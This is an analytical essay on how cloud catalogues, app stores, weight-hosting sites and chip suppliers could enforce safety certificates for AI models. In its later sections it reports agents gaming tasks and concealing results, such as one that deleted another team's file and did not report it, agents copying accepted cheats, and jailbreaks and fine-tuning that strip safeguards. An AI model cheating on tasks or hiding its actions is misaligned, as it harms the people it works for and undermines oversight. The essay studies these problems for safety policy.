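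Businesses could still have a large effect if enough of them objected to the catalogue as a whole. If a platform earns $200 million from business customers, losing more than 5 percent of that income by carrying the model would outweigh the $10 million the model brings in. A certificate could also cover both kinds of safety. Customers who insisted on it to protect their own data would then also pay for tests of outside harm, although developers would have a strong reason to offer them a cheaper certificate without those tests.

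### Incidents that hurt the platform

Some harms to outsiders do hurt the platform as well. Spier and Van Loo mention X, formerly Twitter, which stood to lose up to $75 million in revenue in 2023 when advertisers withdrew after its owner, Elon Musk, posted an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Musk's own post drove those advertisers away, though, and a platform that depends on advertising is unusually vulnerable to bad publicity.

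Hosting a model can also endanger the platform's own machines, since a model that can break into computer systems threatens them before anyone else's. This gives the platform a good reason to test for hacking ability, but not to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, because those victims would be elsewhere. A website that only offers weights for download faces less risk even from hacking.

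A platform's losses from different sources may together be enough to make it refuse a model, even where each alone is too small. If it bore 5 percent of the harm through its reputation, 10 percent through lawsuits and 6 percent through damage to its own systems, its total share would be 21 percent, just above the 20 percent at which it would refuse.

The share of the harm a platform must bear before it refuses a model also depends on how much the platform earns from that model. A site that made only $500,000 from the same model would refuse it once the site bore more than 1 percent of the harm. The companies with the most income at stake therefore need the strongest outside pressure, and dangerous models that are very popular are the hardest to get them to refuse.

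## Which companies could keep an AI model from reaching users?

Only the developer can keep a model from everyone, and only while it keeps the weights private. Cloud companies, app stores and websites that host weights can each block one way of reaching users, but others usually remain. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Companies could therefore enforce a safety certificate fairly well for models that developers offer only through hosted access. For open-weight models, they would have to check for the certificate before the weights are published.

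### Several routes instead of one

An NES game ran only on an NES, so when Nintendo refused to license a game, it closed the game's main route to American players. An AI model can reach the same user through a website, an app, a cloud company or a download.

| Company | What it can withhold | Main ways around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer with hosted access | The model itself, from everyone | A rival's similar model; theft of the weights |
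| Cloud catalogue (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | A place in the catalogue | The developer's own service; another catalogue |
| Site that hosts weights (Hugging Face, ModelScope) | A download page | Another site; copies people already have |
| App store | An app that uses the model | A web browser; apps from outside the store |
| Supplier of computing or chips | Rented machines or new chips | Other suppliers; chips already sold; small models on a laptop |

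When a model can reach users by several routes, one careless company can undo the others' work. Suppose three cloud companies separately judge models for their catalogues, and each would catch a given dangerous model 80 percent of the time. If their judgements are independent, the probability that all three refuse the model is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, so nearly half the time the developer finds at least one company that will take it. If all three relied on a single certifier no better than any of them, the model would be kept out of all three catalogues 80 percent of the time. Platforms could therefore gain from sharing a certificate even if the certifier is no better at testing than they are.

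### Developers that run their own models

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, showed in June 2026 that a company hosting its own models can cut off access for every user. On 9 June it released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order three days later barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. By its own account, Fable had been available to hundreds of millions of people.

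Access returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. By contrast, the order that made Tengen recall its NES games covered cartridges in shops, and the ones players had already bought kept working.

A developer that hosts its model can also repair it. The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests.

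Before the launch, Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations, for thousands of hours in total. But Anthropic decided for itself whether the results were good enough. It had also resisted officials' requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable at any time, but did so only when the government gave it no choice.

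Withdrawing Fable may not have made anyone much safer. Anthropic says every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could reproduce the one attack in the report. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding. But if the finding is correct, an attacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have carried out the same attack with another model the same day.

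Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants that power to come from legislation, with a fair and open process based on technical facts. A certificate required by law could meet those conditions, whereas the June order gave no details of the security concern behind it.

### Cloud catalogues

Amazon, Microsoft and Google carried Anthropic's Fable in their cloud catalogues. A company that already keeps its data with Amazon may prefer to get its models there too, but it can usually buy directly from the developer. Losing one catalogue would therefore hurt Anthropic much less than losing a licence hurt an NES developer. A small developer with no sales staff depends more on the catalogues.

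Amazon's part in the Fable affair is the best evidence of how a cloud company behaves when it finds a fault in a model it carries. Amazon's researchers discovered the jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that calls to senior officials from Amazon and at least five other companies led to the shutdown. Amazon answered that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. In these accounts, Amazon took its concern to the government rather than simply dropping Fable from its own catalogue.

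Amazon had good commercial reasons to act that way, whatever its motives. If Amazon alone had dropped Fable, its customers could have gone to Microsoft or Google, where the jailbreak would still have worked. A government order removed the model from all three at once. If all the catalogues required a certificate, a model without one would be kept out of all of them without an emergency order.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working with Anthropic on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The scale is meant to help companies decide how urgently to respond to a fault. It does not set a standard that a model must meet before a catalogue will list it.

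The technology for enforcing such a standard mostly exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they run, and found that at least one major provider already used the underlying technology commercially for fifteen of them. But Ansari warns that these controls work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not highly skilled. For example, a dishonest company could run a different model from the one it named.

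That trick is hard to use in a cloud company's catalogue, because the company runs the model itself and knows which file it has loaded. It is much easier for a customer who rents plain computers from the same company and loads its own software. Even if Amazon refused to list an uncertified model, a customer could still run that model's published weights on Amazon's machines.

### Sites that host weights

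Hugging Face, the best-known site that hosts model weights, held about 2.1 million models in January 2026 and was gaining thousands more a day. Its nearest Chinese equivalent is ModelScope. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compares the two with three smaller sites.

The researchers studied a danger to people who download models. Some models come with code that runs on the user's computer when the model loads, and some file formats can hide commands among the weights. A malicious upload could steal passwords or give an attacker control of the machine. Between 2 and 4 percent of the models on the three largest sites needed code that runs on loading, a total of about 45,000 collections of files. The researchers ran automated tools over the code and read each site's documentation to see how it protected users.

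| Site | Who can upload | What the site checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Anyone | Scans every upload for malware, dangerous file formats and leaked secrets such as passwords |
| ModelScope | Anyone | No documented scan |
| OpenCSG | Anyone | No documented scan; optional moderation |
| PyTorch Hub | Anyone | No documented scan; asks users whether they trust the source |
| OpenMMLab | Contributors whose work the maintainers accept | People review each contribution |

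One of the tools flagged possible weaknesses in 4.6 percent of the Hugging Face collections and 15.9 percent of ModelScope's. Hugging Face's scanning probably doesn't explain the difference, because the figure for OpenCSG, which has no documented scan, was 4.5 percent. Many of these weaknesses came from careless programming, which a malware scan isn't designed to catch.

All these checks are meant to protect the person who downloads the model. A model that gave excellent instructions for making a nerve agent would pass all of Hugging Face's scans if its files were clean. Hugging Face's verified badges for organisations confirm only who published a model. Nintendo's lockout chip similarly checked where a cartridge came from but not what was on it.

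A hosting site could ask some uploaders for a certificate, but not all of them. If an evaluation cost $500,000, as in the earlier invented example, testing 2.1 million models would cost about $1 trillion. Human review doesn't scale either. OpenMMLab, the one site that reviewed everything, had only 16 collections in the study.

The site would have to limit the rule to the most capable models. One possible threshold comes from the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A certificate rule with that threshold would cover very few uploads, but it would miss some dangerous ones. Siddiq and colleagues note that a landmark release often leads to thousands of altered versions, and removing a model's safeguards takes almost no extra training. To catch such versions, the site would have to trace each one back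 to its original, and uploaders could try to hide the connection.

### App stores and China's registration rule

An app store controls apps, not the models they use. A phone app usually sends its requests to a model on a remote server, and the developer can switch models without changing the app. Apple could approve an app in March and not know which model was answering its users in April. People can also bypass the store by using the same service in a web browser.

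China has nevertheless made app stores enforce outside approval of AI services, more strictly in 2026 than before. Providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a safety assessment and file the service with the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, reports 1,245 filed services by the end of October. Another 955 apps and features had registered with local offices because they use a filed model directly. Each app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, which partly solves the problem of apps hiding which model they use.

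App stores took on this role gradually. The South China Morning Post reported that an August 2022 regulation required them to police the apps they carry. In July 2023, two weeks before the main rules on generative AI took effect, one large store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, the Chinese lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) quote the store's notice to developers, which said the apps were removed because they lacked required permits. They do not name the store, but PYMNTS's *Chinese Tech Giants Begin Enforcing New Government App Rules* identifies it as Apple's and puts the number at more than 100.

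Later rules are more specific. According to HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC*, labelling rules require app stores to ask whether an app offers AI-generated content and check how the app labels it. The clearest duty dates from 15 July 2026 and covers AI companions, which are services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional contact. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a store must verify that such an app has completed its safety assessment and filing. If the store finds a violation, it must act, for example by refusing, suspending or removing the app. In November, TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reported that Apple had given developers a page for submitting compliance filings.

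In this system, the store asks for proof that the model was approved elsewhere and rejects apps that have none, but doesn't judge the model itself. An AI platform would do the same with a safety certificate. The rule also applies to the companies that run the stores. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) reports that Apple, Samsung and five Chinese phone makers had to register the AI built into their own phones.

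Many products have still reached users without meeting the rules, so the stores were not stopping everything. In July 2026 the regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of services and apps with approval in October. The comparison is rough because the regulator may count products differently and some violations may not have concerned registration.

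China's case suggests that distributors can check for approval on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence about the dangers a safety certificate would address. The assessment for AI companions covers training data, the handling of users in crisis and child protection, among other things. The rules also ban political content, including anything that violates "socialist core values". Latham & Watkins' summary mentions no test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The stores act because the law requires it, so their example is little evidence of whether a store would do the same for commercial reasons.

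### Suppliers of computing and chips

Large AI models need much more computing hardware than small ones. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at the same precision and normally needs a server with several specialised chips, which most people who wanted to run the model would have to rent.

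The supply of such servers is concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. A few American cloud companies could make it hard for anyone to run a large uncertified model. They could also pressure developers that offer hosted access to their models, many of which rent computers from these companies. But cutting off a developer entirely over one model would be drastic, and probably a breach of contract unless the contract allowed it.

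Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to require cloud companies to identify customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks identify people who open accounts. This is practical for training, which involves a few large customers and jobs that last for weeks. It is harder when a model is answering millions of short requests, many of them from other programs. Checking what each customer runs would also require looking at private work, and the law on that is much less developed than the technology.

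A chip maker has less control than a cloud company because it normally can't control a chip after selling it. It can refuse new sales, but some buyers will get chips another way. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American authorities broke it up.

### Why a lock like Nintendo's would not work on published weights

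Nintendo could lock the NES because its games ran on nothing else and every copy needed a key chip. An AI model's weights are a file that anyone can copy perfectly at almost no cost, and they run on general-purpose machines from many makers, none of which requires a key.

Publishing weights is also irreversible. In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model with a 5 percent chance of containing a dangerous ability nobody has noticed. If the model has that ability and people can keep using it indefinitely, the harm will come to $4 billion. With hosted access, the developer notices the first attacks and withdraws the model after 1 percent of that harm, or $40 million.

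| | Hosted access | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm without a test | 0.05 × $40 million = $2 million | 0.05 × $4 billion = $200 million |
| Expected harm if a test before release catches 80 percent of dangerous models | $400,000 | $40 million |
| Value of the test | $1.6 million | $160 million |

The same test is a hundred times as valuable for the open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the weights once they are released. A certifier could reasonably approve a hosted model despite some doubts and monitor it after release, but it would need to be much surer before approving the release of weights.

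### For and against restricting open-weight models

People who favour restrictions point out that safeguards on published weights are easy to remove. Gomes, who opposes relying on restrictions, accepts this and cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can strip a model's safeguards in minutes. Open-weight models are also getting close to the best closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports the same institute's July estimate that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind in hacking ability.

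Gomes replies that restrictions would move the risk instead of reducing it. He says people who lost normal access to open-weight models would turn to informal copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can watch them. His evidence comes from related cases, such as chip smuggling and office workers' use of AI tools their employers have banned. These cases show that some people evade restrictions, but not that as many people would run dangerous models as before. Still, the people most determined to get around a ban would probably include the attackers it was meant to stop.

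He also argues that closed models can have the same weakness. Researchers used OpenAI's paid customisation service to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten training examples and less than $0.20. This argument is less convincing because OpenAI could screen the examples that customers submit, close an account or withdraw the service, while a developer that has published its weights can do none of these things.

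His argument about poorer countries is stronger. Only 39 countries host public cloud centres, and only 30 of those have centres with the specialised chips AI needs. For most of the others, an open-weight model that runs on ordinary machines is the main alternative to sending their data abroad. Restricting such models would harm these countries in ways that American and European governments have little reason to consider.

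The extra harm from a new release also depends on what people can already download. If similar models are available and 95 percent of the harm in the example would happen anyway, the release adds $10 million of expected harm, not $200 million. Developers can make this argument about every release except the first of its kind, and each may be right about its own model even as the overall danger keeps rising.

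No single country could restrict all the leading models. Hedlin notes that most of the capable ones are Chinese, including recent versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM. China is thus the main source of weights that people can use without an app store, though it also has the strictest rules for app stores. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable.

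In the United States, the Trump administration considered limits on open-weight models in July 2026, and much of the industry objected. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that by 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed a letter against early restrictions. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) credits the letter to Nvidia and adds that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people noticed their absence. Anthropic did not sign, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that it also opposes a blanket ban. Masnick suspects that Anthropic's conditions would ban whatever makes these models useful. All these companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, while Anthropic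 competes with these models and has never released one.

A compulsory certificate might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether American law treats weights as speech, and advises anyone designing a licensing system to include free speech protections either way. The First Amendment restricts the government, so a website that chose to require certificates would not face the same challenge.

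### Signed weights and checks in chips

A digital signature could show that a downloaded model is the one the certifier tested. The certifier would run the file of weights through a standard formula to produce a short number, or fingerprint, that changes if even one weight changes. The certifier would then sign the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature without that key, as the locks on modern consoles do.

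Hosting sites and cloud catalogues could check signatures automatically, at hardly any cost. Signing weights has been proposed for these sites but is not currently required. Siddiq and colleagues recommend compulsory checks on where files come from and whether anyone has altered them, but found no signature requirement in the five sites' documented upload checks.

A signature covers one exact file, so it no longer matches if someone compresses a certified model to fit on a laptop, even though the change may be harmless. The certifier would have to approve common compressed versions in advance or leave thousands of them unsigned. An ordinary computer will also run unsigned files, so a signature helps honest users and platforms but doesn't stop an attacker.

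Some researchers therefore want to build the check into the chip. Gomes supports attestation, in which a chip produces a verifiable report of what it is running. A chip might then limit the computing power available to any job without such a report. Other designs would let a chip confirm which country it is in or keep a model's weights encrypted while the model runs.

A limit on unreported jobs would restrict training much more than use, because training a large model takes far more computing than answering one question. A limit high enough to allow video games and scientific work might also allow people to run a fairly capable model. A chip that blocked all unsigned models would be stricter, but it would have to distinguish a model's calculations from those of a weather forecast, and it would prevent researchers from running models they had just made.

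These checks would also come late, like the lock Sega added to the Genesis, because AI chips without them are already in data centres and homes around the world. Gomes acknowledges this problem, along with the difficulty of verifying reports from very large numbers of chips and the threat to civil liberties. Ansari assessed twenty controls and found none adequate against a hostile government that ran models itself. Chip-level checks may become useful in new data centres, but for now a certificate would have to rely on companies refusing uncertified models.

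### Which models a certificate could cover

Companies could best enforce a certification requirement for closed models, because the developer can hold a model back until it passes and withdraw it if the certifier revokes its approval. Cloud providers can also keep uncertified models out of their catalogues, which would matter most to developers that depend on those catalogues for customers. A large developer with its own popular service could ignore the catalogues, so only a law, or a refusal by the companies that rent it computers, could force it to comply.

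The best time to block a large open-weight model is before it is published. A hosting site could refuse the upload, but a determined developer could publish the weights elsewhere within minutes. Model catalogues and companies that rent out computers could still make an uncertified model harder to use. They would probably stop most businesses, which want a supplier they can hold to a contract, but not a government or criminal group with its own servers.

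Companies can do little to keep small open-weight models from users once someone has published them. App stores could refuse apps that contain them, and hosting sites could take down the copies they find, but people could keep running copies they had already downloaded.

Certifying only closed models would therefore delay public access to dangerous abilities. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind in hacking ability, a skill that a certifier kept out of every hosted model could still be free to download about half a year later. Khawam (2026) makes a similar point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He thinks export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Half a year could be enough to repair the most important software before attackers got the same tools, if defenders could use the closed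 model in the meantime.

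## What would an AI model have to pass to be certified?

To earn a safety certificate, an AI model would have to pass tests for specific dangers, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or break into a company's computers. The certificate would cover one version of the model, running with stated safeguards, for a limited time. It would not guarantee safety, because some dangerous models would pass even a good test. If few models are dangerous, most of those that fail may be safe.

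### Why a model is harder to review than a game

Nintendo reviewed finished games. The program on a cartridge never changed after it left the factory, and a tester could see all the text in a long game in 50 or 60 hours. Nintendo's reviewers still missed that players could microwave a hamster in *Maniac Mansion*, but they would have found it with more hours of play.

Nobody can test an AI model on every request it might receive. With only 1,000 common words, a person can form 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different 20-word requests. Most would be nonsense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to try. An evaluator therefore has to test a sample, and a model that behaves well on the sample may behave badly on a request nobody thought of.

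The model may also change after the test, because its developer releases updates and customers may fine-tune it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, can weaken the model's safeguards. Customers also connect models to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. With tools, a model that could otherwise only explain how to break into a network may be able to break into one itself.

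Successive models from one developer can differ widely in their ability to break into computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with no deliberate weaknesses and had three OpenAI models try to break in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. A certificate based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been no guide to what the later models could do.

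### The parts of a certificate

The closest existing document to a certificate is a system card, a developer's published account of a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It sets out tests for two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical", describes the safeguards, and includes a log of changes. It isn't a certificate, because OpenAI wrote it about its own model, but a certifier could use a similar structure.

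The next table fills in a certificate for an imaginary model with hosted access.

| Part | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | Breaking into company networks |
| Threshold | The model needs safeguards if it can break into any of 12 test networks |
| Tests | 12 attempts with safeguards off; then 1,000 attempts by hired attackers to get past the safeguards |
| Safeguards | A classifier that blocks dangerous requests; bans for repeat offenders; no more than 5 of the 1,000 attempts may succeed |
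| Version covered | Model 3.1, with web search but no ability to run commands |
| Expiry | Six months after issue |
| Triggers for retesting | New weights, a new tool, a weaker safeguard or a serious incident |
| Withdrawal | If the developer does not repair a serious fault within 14 days |

Each test has to target a specific hazard, because nobody can test for harm in general. Passing a hacking test gives no evidence about a model's chemical weapons risk, so a platform screening for both would need two results.

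The threshold and the first set of tests concern what the model can do with its safeguards off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of this kind and warns that the results do not describe the models in public use, which have safeguards on. A certifier therefore needs separate tests of the safeguards. An open-weight model would have to pass with its safeguards off, since anyone who downloads it can remove them.

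Safeguards that look strong may still give way to a patient attacker. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one testing company's results, measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. The figure is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

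1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. These estimates assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, and a provider can ban someone who keeps trying. The certifier should therefore test the safeguards against repeated attacks, including how quickly the provider notices them.

The certifier could identify the version by the fingerprint of its weights. For a hosted model, the certificate also has to list the tools and classifiers, because the same weights with a new tool or a weaker classifier amount to a different product.

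A certificate needs an expiry date even if the model never changes, because attackers find new methods and tests go out of date. Understanding AI reports that the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to GPT-4's 86.4 percent by 2023. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting the results. AISI's hardest network may be going out of date too, now that a model has completed every test on it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

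Some events should end a certificate early. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring, and reassess after a new release or a serious incident. But retesting should be proportionate to the change, because requiring a full set of tests for every small update would give developers a reason to delay repairs.

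Withdrawing a certificate would be the hardest step for a certifier to take, because thousands of businesses may already depend on the model, as many did on Anthropic's Fable when the company switched it off. A certifier that could only withdraw the whole certificate might ignore moderate faults. It would be better if it could also impose smaller penalties, such as making the developer disable one tool.

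### How much the certifier can verify

A test result is less reliable if the evaluator had to take the developer's word for what it was testing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence people can have in an audit. They designed the levels for audits of whole companies, but a model's certificate could also state a level.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
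| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended as a starting point for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with more access to private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
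| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The level does not measure how safe a model is, since an AAL-2 audit could find a model dangerous and an AAL-1 audit could pass one that is safe. Buyers might well mistake the level for a safety grade, just as Nintendo's customers could read more into its seal than it guaranteed.

Since AAL-4 is not yet possible, no certifier can rule out serious deception by a developer. For example, a developer might submit a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells. Cloud companies could catch this by comparing the two versions' fingerprints.

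Brundage and colleagues also think that testing models one at a time leaves out too much. A developer whose model passes every test may guard the weights so poorly that someone steals them, or may use a more dangerous model internally that it never releases. A platform could address this by requiring both a periodic audit of the company and a certificate for each version of a model. One audit could cover several releases, which would save work.

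### What an imperfect test lets through

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Certified | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Submitted | 5 | 95 | 100 |

One dangerous model gets a certificate. Of the models refused, 9.5 out of 13.5, or about 70 percent, are safe. The test still cuts the share of dangerous models on the platform from 5 percent to 1.2 percent. Most of the refused models are safe because safe models outnumbered dangerous ones 19 to 1 before the test. If only 1 of the 100 were dangerous, about 93 percent of the refused models would be safe.

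Suppose the certifier adopted a stricter pass mark that caught 95 percent of dangerous models but wrongly failed 30 percent of safe ones. On average, it would certify 0.25 dangerous models instead of 1, and refuse 28.5 safe models instead of 9.5. The stricter mark would therefore keep out another 0.75 dangerous models and another 19 safe ones. It is worth adopting if a dangerous model does more than about 25 times as much harm as the loss of a safe one (19 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 25). A model that could help cause a mass-casualty attack would easily meet that condition, but one that sometimes gives rude answers would not.

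Giving refused models a second, more careful review would help their developers. If that review catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones, the number of safe models refused falls from 9.5 to about 1. But the number of dangerous models certified rises from 1 to 1.4, because even a review that is better than the original test clears some dangerous models that the test had caught.

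A real certifier would not know its error rates. It could count complaints from developers about being refused certification, but a dangerous model that passed might go unnoticed for years. The certifier could estimate the share of dangerous models it catches by giving its evaluators some models that other researchers had deliberately made dangerous and counting how many they found.

### Where to put the pass mark

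Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, shows how much models can differ on one measure, reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to satisfy whoever or whatever checks the result. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the user asks an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) to free up space in shared storage. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

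Gray Swan has scored 20 models on this test. The table combines some of these results with figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
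| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A certifier could easily justify failing the last two, since the developers of the best models have cut cheating to a few percent. Google's three results also show why a certifier should assess each model rather than the company that makes it.

A pass mark of 1 percent would be harder to defend, because Astra would pass and Sol would fail although the difference between them could be luck. The certifier would need about 8,000 independent runs of each model to tell a true rate of 0.8 percent from one of 1.1 percent with reasonable confidence. Even a model that never cheated in 100 runs could have a true rate of nearly 3 percent. The certifier might therefore pass models below 5 percent, fail those above 10 percent and run more tests on those in between,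 which on these scores would include Neon.

An average can also hide where a model cheats. A model that cheated every time in 1 of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, the same as a model that cheated 4 percent of the time in every scenario. The first might be fine for a customer who never gives it that kind of task, but dangerous for one who does. Cheating by deleting another team's work also matters more than taking a harmless shortcut. As with Nintendo's forty-point score, the worst faults need a separate pass-or-fail rule.

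Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. A certifier would probably have to do the same, although a developer whose model failed would then find it harder to check whether the test was fair.

### A model among other models

Businesses increasingly run several agents together, sometimes from different developers. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town to test whether this changes how models behave. Agents could move around, talk, use more than 120 tools and vote on rules. The researchers ran five copies of the town for 15 days. Four each used a single model, from Anthropic, xAI, Google or OpenAI, and the fifth used a mixture.

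The towns started with the same roles and rules, but their outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the loss of the entire population. Agents using the same model also behaved differently in the mixed town than in a town where every agent used that model. Akkil and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge the whole deployed system, including the other agents and the environment, not just the model.

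With one town of each kind, some of the differences could be due to chance, and a simulated town is very different from an office. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, and controlled what each agent saw of its teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When they saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

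A model with a low cheating score could become much less reliable when it works with one that cheats. The certifier cannot test every combination, because 20 models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. But it could add a standard test in which the model works alongside an agent that cheats, and report that score separately. A platform that offers models for customers to combine does not control the final system, so the customer would still have to test it.

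### The argument over perplexity

Most safety tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare models by a more general measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its loss over *N* tokens is

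*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and its perplexity is e raised to the power *L*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not pass until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects further progress to bring major new abilities that perhaps nobody is testing for yet (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects models to get better at noticing tests. A general measure such as perplexity is attractive for both reasons. Pachocki proposed the limits to control the pace of development, not to certify products, but a certifier would have the same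 difficulty choosing what to measure.

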